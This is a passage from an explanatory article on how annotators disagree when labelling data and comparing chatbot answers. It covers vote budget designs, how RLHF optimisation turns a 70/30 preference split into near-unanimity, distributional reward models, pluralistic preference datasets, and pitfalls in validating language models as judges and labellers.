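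The common choice of three to five votes per item is a tolerable compromise for a team with several of these aims, though it isn't the best design for any one of them. Three votes per item gave Kohli's model most of the available improvement in matching vote shares. With three votes, a team can also see which items are contested, though not reliably.

A larger budget allows a mixed design, with single votes on most items and many votes on a random sample. A team that can afford 20,000 labels, for example, could collect 20 votes on each of 250 comments and one vote on each of 15,000 others. It could use the 15,000 as varied training data and the 250 to measure how much people disagree and how well a model predicts that disagreement. The sample must be random, because picking comments that already looked contested would exaggerate disagreement.

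### A procedure for choosing a design and releasing the votes

1. **Write down what the labels are for.** The team should decide whether annotators will apply a written policy or give their own opinions and, if the latter, whose opinions it wants. It should also decide how small a difference between models it needs to detect.

2. **Run a pilot.** Twenty votes on each of 50 random items cost 1,000 labels, or 5 percent of a 20,000-label budget, and can count towards the final dataset. Asking some annotators to label a few items again two weeks later gives an estimate of how much they waver. A team with only 1,000 labels in total can't afford such a pilot and should choose the design that suits its main aim.

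3. **Test designs on the pilot data.** The team can resample the pilot to simulate, say, 1,000 items with one vote and 100 items with ten, using the score it plans to report. It should resample whole annotators, because treating their votes as independent makes the budget look more adequate than it is. The simulation should also include models that fail on particular kinds of text, or it may recommend a test with only a handful of items.

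4. **Assign the items carefully.** The team should shuffle the items before assigning them and limit how many each person can label. If it is comparing systems, the same person should judge all their outputs for a given input.

5. **Release each vote separately, with a stable annotator ID.** Without the ID, other researchers can't train per-annotator models or run realistic significance tests. Wen and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier claim about matching annotators to items after discovering that the three label columns they had used for IEMOCAP didn't correspond to three fixed people. Two of their other datasets had columns without stable identities, and a fourth had only vote counts. None recorded when each label arrived. A useful release would include the time of each vote, the batch, the version of the guidelines, any repeated labels, and how many annotators the team removed and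 why.

6. **Decide separately about personal information.** A random ID that the team uses in only one dataset reveals much less than a detailed profile, which can single out one annotator. The team should publish broad categories or share the details only with researchers who agree to protect them. It should leave out any group membership that could put someone in danger, even if this prevents others from studying how the group voted.

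## Preference data and language models as labellers

Developers train chat models partly on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Annotators often disagree about these choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two annotators preferred the same summary 72 percent of the time. A single annotator's choice matched the researchers' choice 72 percent of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators matched it 77 percent.

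*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used only one annotator for most comparisons to save money. Its roughly 40 annotators agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

### How a 70/30 split becomes 4,800 to 1

The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of answers A and B into the chance that a person prefers A:

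P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a short answer, A, and 30 percent prefer a detailed one, B. The formula gives 0.70 when the gap between the scores is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847. A reward model can learn this gap from one vote per comparison if it sees many similar comparisons, because about 70 percent of randomly chosen voters will pick the short answer.

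Developers then adjust the chat model to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty weight is β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the best solution to this problem, which implies

new odds of A over B = original odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

If the original model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds are e^8.47, or about 4,800 to 1. The reward model captured the 70/30 split, but optimisation removed it. Unlike majority voting, which exaggerates the common opinion before the reward model is trained, optimisation exaggerates it afterwards, so collecting more votes on each comparison doesn't prevent this.

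The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A, starting from equal odds.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Without a penalty, the model would always give A, even if only 51 percent of people preferred it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it has the same penalty weight and ideal solution. In practice, training usually stops before it reaches that solution, so the model keeps more of the minority's preference.

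The original model also affects the result. If it gives A nine times as often as B, then even with β = 1 the trained model gives A 95 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which would reproduce the 70/30 split exactly. This produced unnatural text when applied directly to a small model, so they restricted it to answers that the original model considered likely. The mismatch with the reward model's preferences then fell by 29 percent for one language model and 41 percent for another. They didn't measure the mismatch with people's preferences.

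A chat model shouldn't necessarily reproduce the split in annotators' preferences. If 70 percent of users prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer B, a model that always gives A pleases 70 percent of them, while one that picks A at random 70 percent of the time pleases only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent. Preserving the minority's preference helps most when the model can find out what a particular user wants or can offer both answers.

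### What a comparison doesn't record

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grants lowers each high-income user's benefit by 1 point and raises each low-income user's by 10. If 80 percent of users have high incomes, mentioning the grants raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80 percent of the comparisons favour the answer without them, so the reward model learns to favour it too.

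Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that annotators compare every pair equally often.) The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A:

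| Answer | Chance of beating the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B. A would have won if the developers had never included C, so the choice of answers to compare can change the winner without anyone changing their mind. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would win.

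Distributional preference learning tries to detect such conflicts by predicting a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance that someone prefers A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is one point higher, the chance is 92 percent when both spreads are 0.5 and 64 percent when both are 2.

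The team tested the method on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The text of an answer accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness data, 77 percent with the harmlessness data and 53 percent with both. The method detected a conflict without using information about which instruction each annotator followed. The experiment didn't test whether it can detect differences of opinion among people who follow the same instruction, which is harder.

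The predicted ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A distributional model that ranked answers by the low end of their predicted range did so for 13 percent, though its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. Under this rule, a few strong objections can be enough to reject an answer, which makes sense for safety but could favour bland answers on matters of taste.

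### Disagreement in real preference data

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement.

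The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and judged why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

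Much of this disagreement is about style, so not every split in preference data is a conflict of values. The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their list can't establish this, because it has no category for annotators who misread an answer or clicked carelessly.

The worked example assumed that the reward model learns the 70/30 split, but real reward models often don't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models could distinguish contested pairs from pairs annotators agreed on. The last column shows how often each model rated a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair annotators agreed on, where guessing would score 50 percent.

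| Reward model (MultiPref) | Predicts annotators' choices | Recognises contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer, trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% |
| One score per answer, trained on every vote | 64.8% | 43.8% |
| Average and spread per answer | 66.4% | 61.5% |

Keeping every vote didn't help the models that give each answer one score. One possible reason is that two nearly equal scores can mean either that annotators have no preference or that half of them strongly prefer each answer. Predicting a spread of scores helped without lowering accuracy, but a result of 61.5 percent still means many mistakes.

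### Who chose, and from which answers

Recording who made each choice would let developers look for patterns behind these splits. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and rated the replies. The researchers linked every rating to a profile of the person's background and stated preferences. Participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy matters but were widely split on whether a model should share their values. The sample is mostly White, Western and educated, and everyone speaks English.

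PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. This shows what different people want to talk about, but it makes it difficult to tell whether two people rated replies differently because of their tastes or because they had different conversations. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built the Community Alignment dataset with more overlap:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
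|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separate data for each annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

The team calls its dataset the first preference dataset in which several people judged the same prompts. But MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had several annotators per pair, so the advance is the larger number of people.

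Even ten annotators can't express a preference by voting if none of the candidate replies satisfies it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, this difference can't be seen in the votes.

To see how often this happens, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The usual English answers of 21 language models covered the values of only 41 percent of participants. The survey probably exaggerates how much these values matter in ordinary use, because the answers were designed to differ on them and the main analysis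 left out every case where someone chose a standard model answer.

When the team sampled four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values. Models trained on the independently sampled answers barely learned to favour a chosen value, while those trained on the varied answers beat their original versions in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. Because a language model both chose among the answers and scored the results, the experiment shows that varied answers make such preferences learnable, but not that people would be happier with the trained models.

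### Training on several groups' preferences

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), developers often group annotators by demographics or by similar choices and train a reward model for each group. They can also model individuals by using a few of each person's choices to weight a set of shared reward scores. Epstein and colleagues' 25 questions about values served a similar purpose.

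A small group may have too few comparisons to train a good reward model of its own. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes using a general reward model to find the comparisons that matter most. The method drops comparisons on which the group and the general model agree, then gives less weight to those on which they differ sharply, so that the new model doesn't become too one-sided. But the sharpest differences may be the ones the group cares about most.

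Another way to save money is to let a language model simulate most people's choices and collect real votes where the simulation is poor. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tested this on four collections of role-play data, giving priority to one group and to people whom the simulation represented badly. Using human labels for 20 percent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in how well models trained only on simulated choices and models trained only on real ones predicted preferences.

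*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing all such methods on new questions and groups and reporting results by group, because a good average can hide a failure for one group.

### When a language model is the judge

Developers increasingly use a language model to judge other models' answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such a judge declared a winner on 73.8 percent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1 percent of pairs where people agreed. When people were divided over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal 18 percent. A model that refuses whenever some users would object will therefore get lower scores from such a judge.

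One proposal is to remove contested examples from general benchmarks. Removing them makes the scores fairer, but the benchmark no longer tests how a model handles requests that divide its users. A separate test of contested examples, scored against the spread of human votes, would measure this.

Before relying on a language model as a judge, teams usually check that its labels match people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show how this check can mislead in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Annotators are usually made to choose one label, even if they think several would be reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy, and they use the term response set for all the labels a person considers reasonable.

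Suppose 20 percent of annotators think only "hateful" fits the comment about the changed street, 50 percent think only "not hateful" fits, and 30 percent find both reasonable. If the last group chooses at random, 35 percent of all votes will be "hateful", although 50 percent of annotators consider that label reasonable. The table compares these annotators with two imaginary judges that each label the comment many times.

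| | Only "hateful" | Both | Only "not hateful" | Says "hateful" when forced to choose | Finds "hateful" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

Judge 1 has exactly the same response sets as people, but when both labels are reasonable it always answers "not hateful". Judge 2 never treats both labels as reasonable. Judge 2 looks perfect when scored on forced choices, while judge 1 is off by 15 points. Scoring them on response sets reverses the ranking. Soft labels don't solve this problem, because they are shares of forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the task specifies what annotators should do when several labels fit, such as choosing "maybe".

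One study compared eight language models on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked best and Mistral Small came seventh when measured by forced choices. When measured by response sets, Mistral Small was best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which texts to filter were 30 percent less consistent with people's.

However, the team collected response sets for these tasks only from the models, so they tried a range of assumptions about people's. The experiment shows that the ranking can change under plausible assumptions, but it does not show that Mistral Small was the better judge. Measures based on vote shares also did nearly as well as response sets until people were assumed to have a 20 to 30 percent chance of accepting a label they had not picked when forced to choose one.

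A team can find out which case applies by asking people for both kinds of answer on a small part of the data. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to correct most of the problem.

### Correcting a model's labels by group

A language model that labels texts by itself can be too strict or too lenient, as GPT-5.6 Terra was too strict about sexism in Arabic. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, use a small human sample to correct such errors separately for each group of annotators. They call the method Perspective-Driven Inference:

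1. A language model rates every text.
2. A random sample of people from each group rate some of the texts.
3. A second model learns which groups' ratings the language model predicts worst.
4. The team collects more human ratings from those groups and repeats step 3 after each batch.
5. For each group, the team adds the average difference between the human and model ratings to the model's average.

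If the model's average rating for a group is 2.5 out of 5, and people in the group rate texts 0.7 points lower on average than the model does, the corrected figure is 1.8. Step 5 gives less weight to ratings that were more likely to be collected, so the extra sampling doesn't bias the result. A rating with a 40 percent chance of collection counts 2.5 times, and one with a 20 percent chance counts five times.

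The table shows the average error in percentage points when the team could collect 200 of about 1,000 human ratings. "Model alone" uses the best of three prompts in each row. The model was GPT-5.2 for politeness and offensiveness, and gpt-oss-120b for sarcasm.

| Task and group | Model alone | Corrected, random sample | Corrected, Perspective-Driven Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, average of age groups | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
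| Politeness, aged 50 and over | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Offensiveness, average of age groups | 14.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Offensiveness, aged 50 and over | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Sarcasm, average of ethnic groups | 11.6 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Sarcasm, Black annotators | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.2 |

The method helped the group that the model predicted worst, but a random sample gave a lower average error on all three tasks. The big improvement on offensiveness came from using human ratings at all, and choosing them adaptively added only 0.4 points for older annotators. For politeness, the true figure for people aged 50 and over was an average of only about 46 ratings, so small differences there don't mean much.

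Step 3 can also treat disagreement within a group as poor prediction. If people in a group disagree strongly, no single prediction fits them all, so the method will collect more ratings from them even if the model predicts their average correctly.

Adaptive sampling is useful only if the model predicts some groups' labels less accurately than others'. Mehrotra and colleagues found no clear evidence of such a gap in a dataset on irony or in the Brexit tweets labelled by Muslim immigrants and other UK residents, so they didn't use the method there. But a model can overpredict hate for one group of Brexit annotators and underpredict it for the other while having the same error rate for both, so a team would still need human ratings from each group.

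### Can models predict how people will divide?

Asking a language model to answer as a particular kind of person would be much cheaper than recruiting such a person. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this approach by giving eight models the annotator's gender, age and education. For offensiveness, the description increased the error of six of the eight models compared with a plain prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rose from 28.9 to 48.4 points. Showing it ten human ratings instead reduced its error to 5.3 points, and ratings helped seven of the eight models. The models probably erred mainly because they used the scale differently from people, which a description of the annotator doesn't correct.

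*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that language models were often better than human annotators at predicting a group's average judgement, even when the annotators belonged to the group. The models' advantage was clearest when there were few annotators, but people did better in one test of sensitivity to differences between groups.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results with descriptions, because one person is an unreliable guide to a group's average. Suppose individual estimates typically miss the average by 1 point. The average of n independent estimates misses by about 1/√n points, so a model that is always off by 0.4 points is more accurate than the average of up to six people, but less accurate than the average of seven. Models can therefore be useful when a team can afford only a few annotators per group, although the team still needs some human ratings to measure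 the model's error.

Predicting an average is easier than predicting how people will divide. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) recommends checking whether a model is less certain about texts that divide people more, and whether the share it predicts for each label matches the share of people who chose it. A model can pass the first check and fail the second. If 20 percent of people would call a comment hateful and the model predicts 80 percent, it is right about how divided they are but wrong about which side is larger. According to the paper, training pushes language models towards the majority label, especially when answers are checked automatically.

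A model's inconsistency may still help identify texts on which human annotators disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that models gave when researchers reworded the prompt. Most of the open models tested, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, changed their labels more often on texts that divided human annotators. The main exception, Mistral, changed its labels less often on those texts.

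A team could use these changes to choose texts for more human votes, after checking that the pattern holds for its own model. It shouldn't treat the share of prompts that produce "hateful" as the share of people who would choose that label, because rewording the prompt only shows how sensitive one model is to wording. A model that gives the same label every time may be missing the minority's reading.
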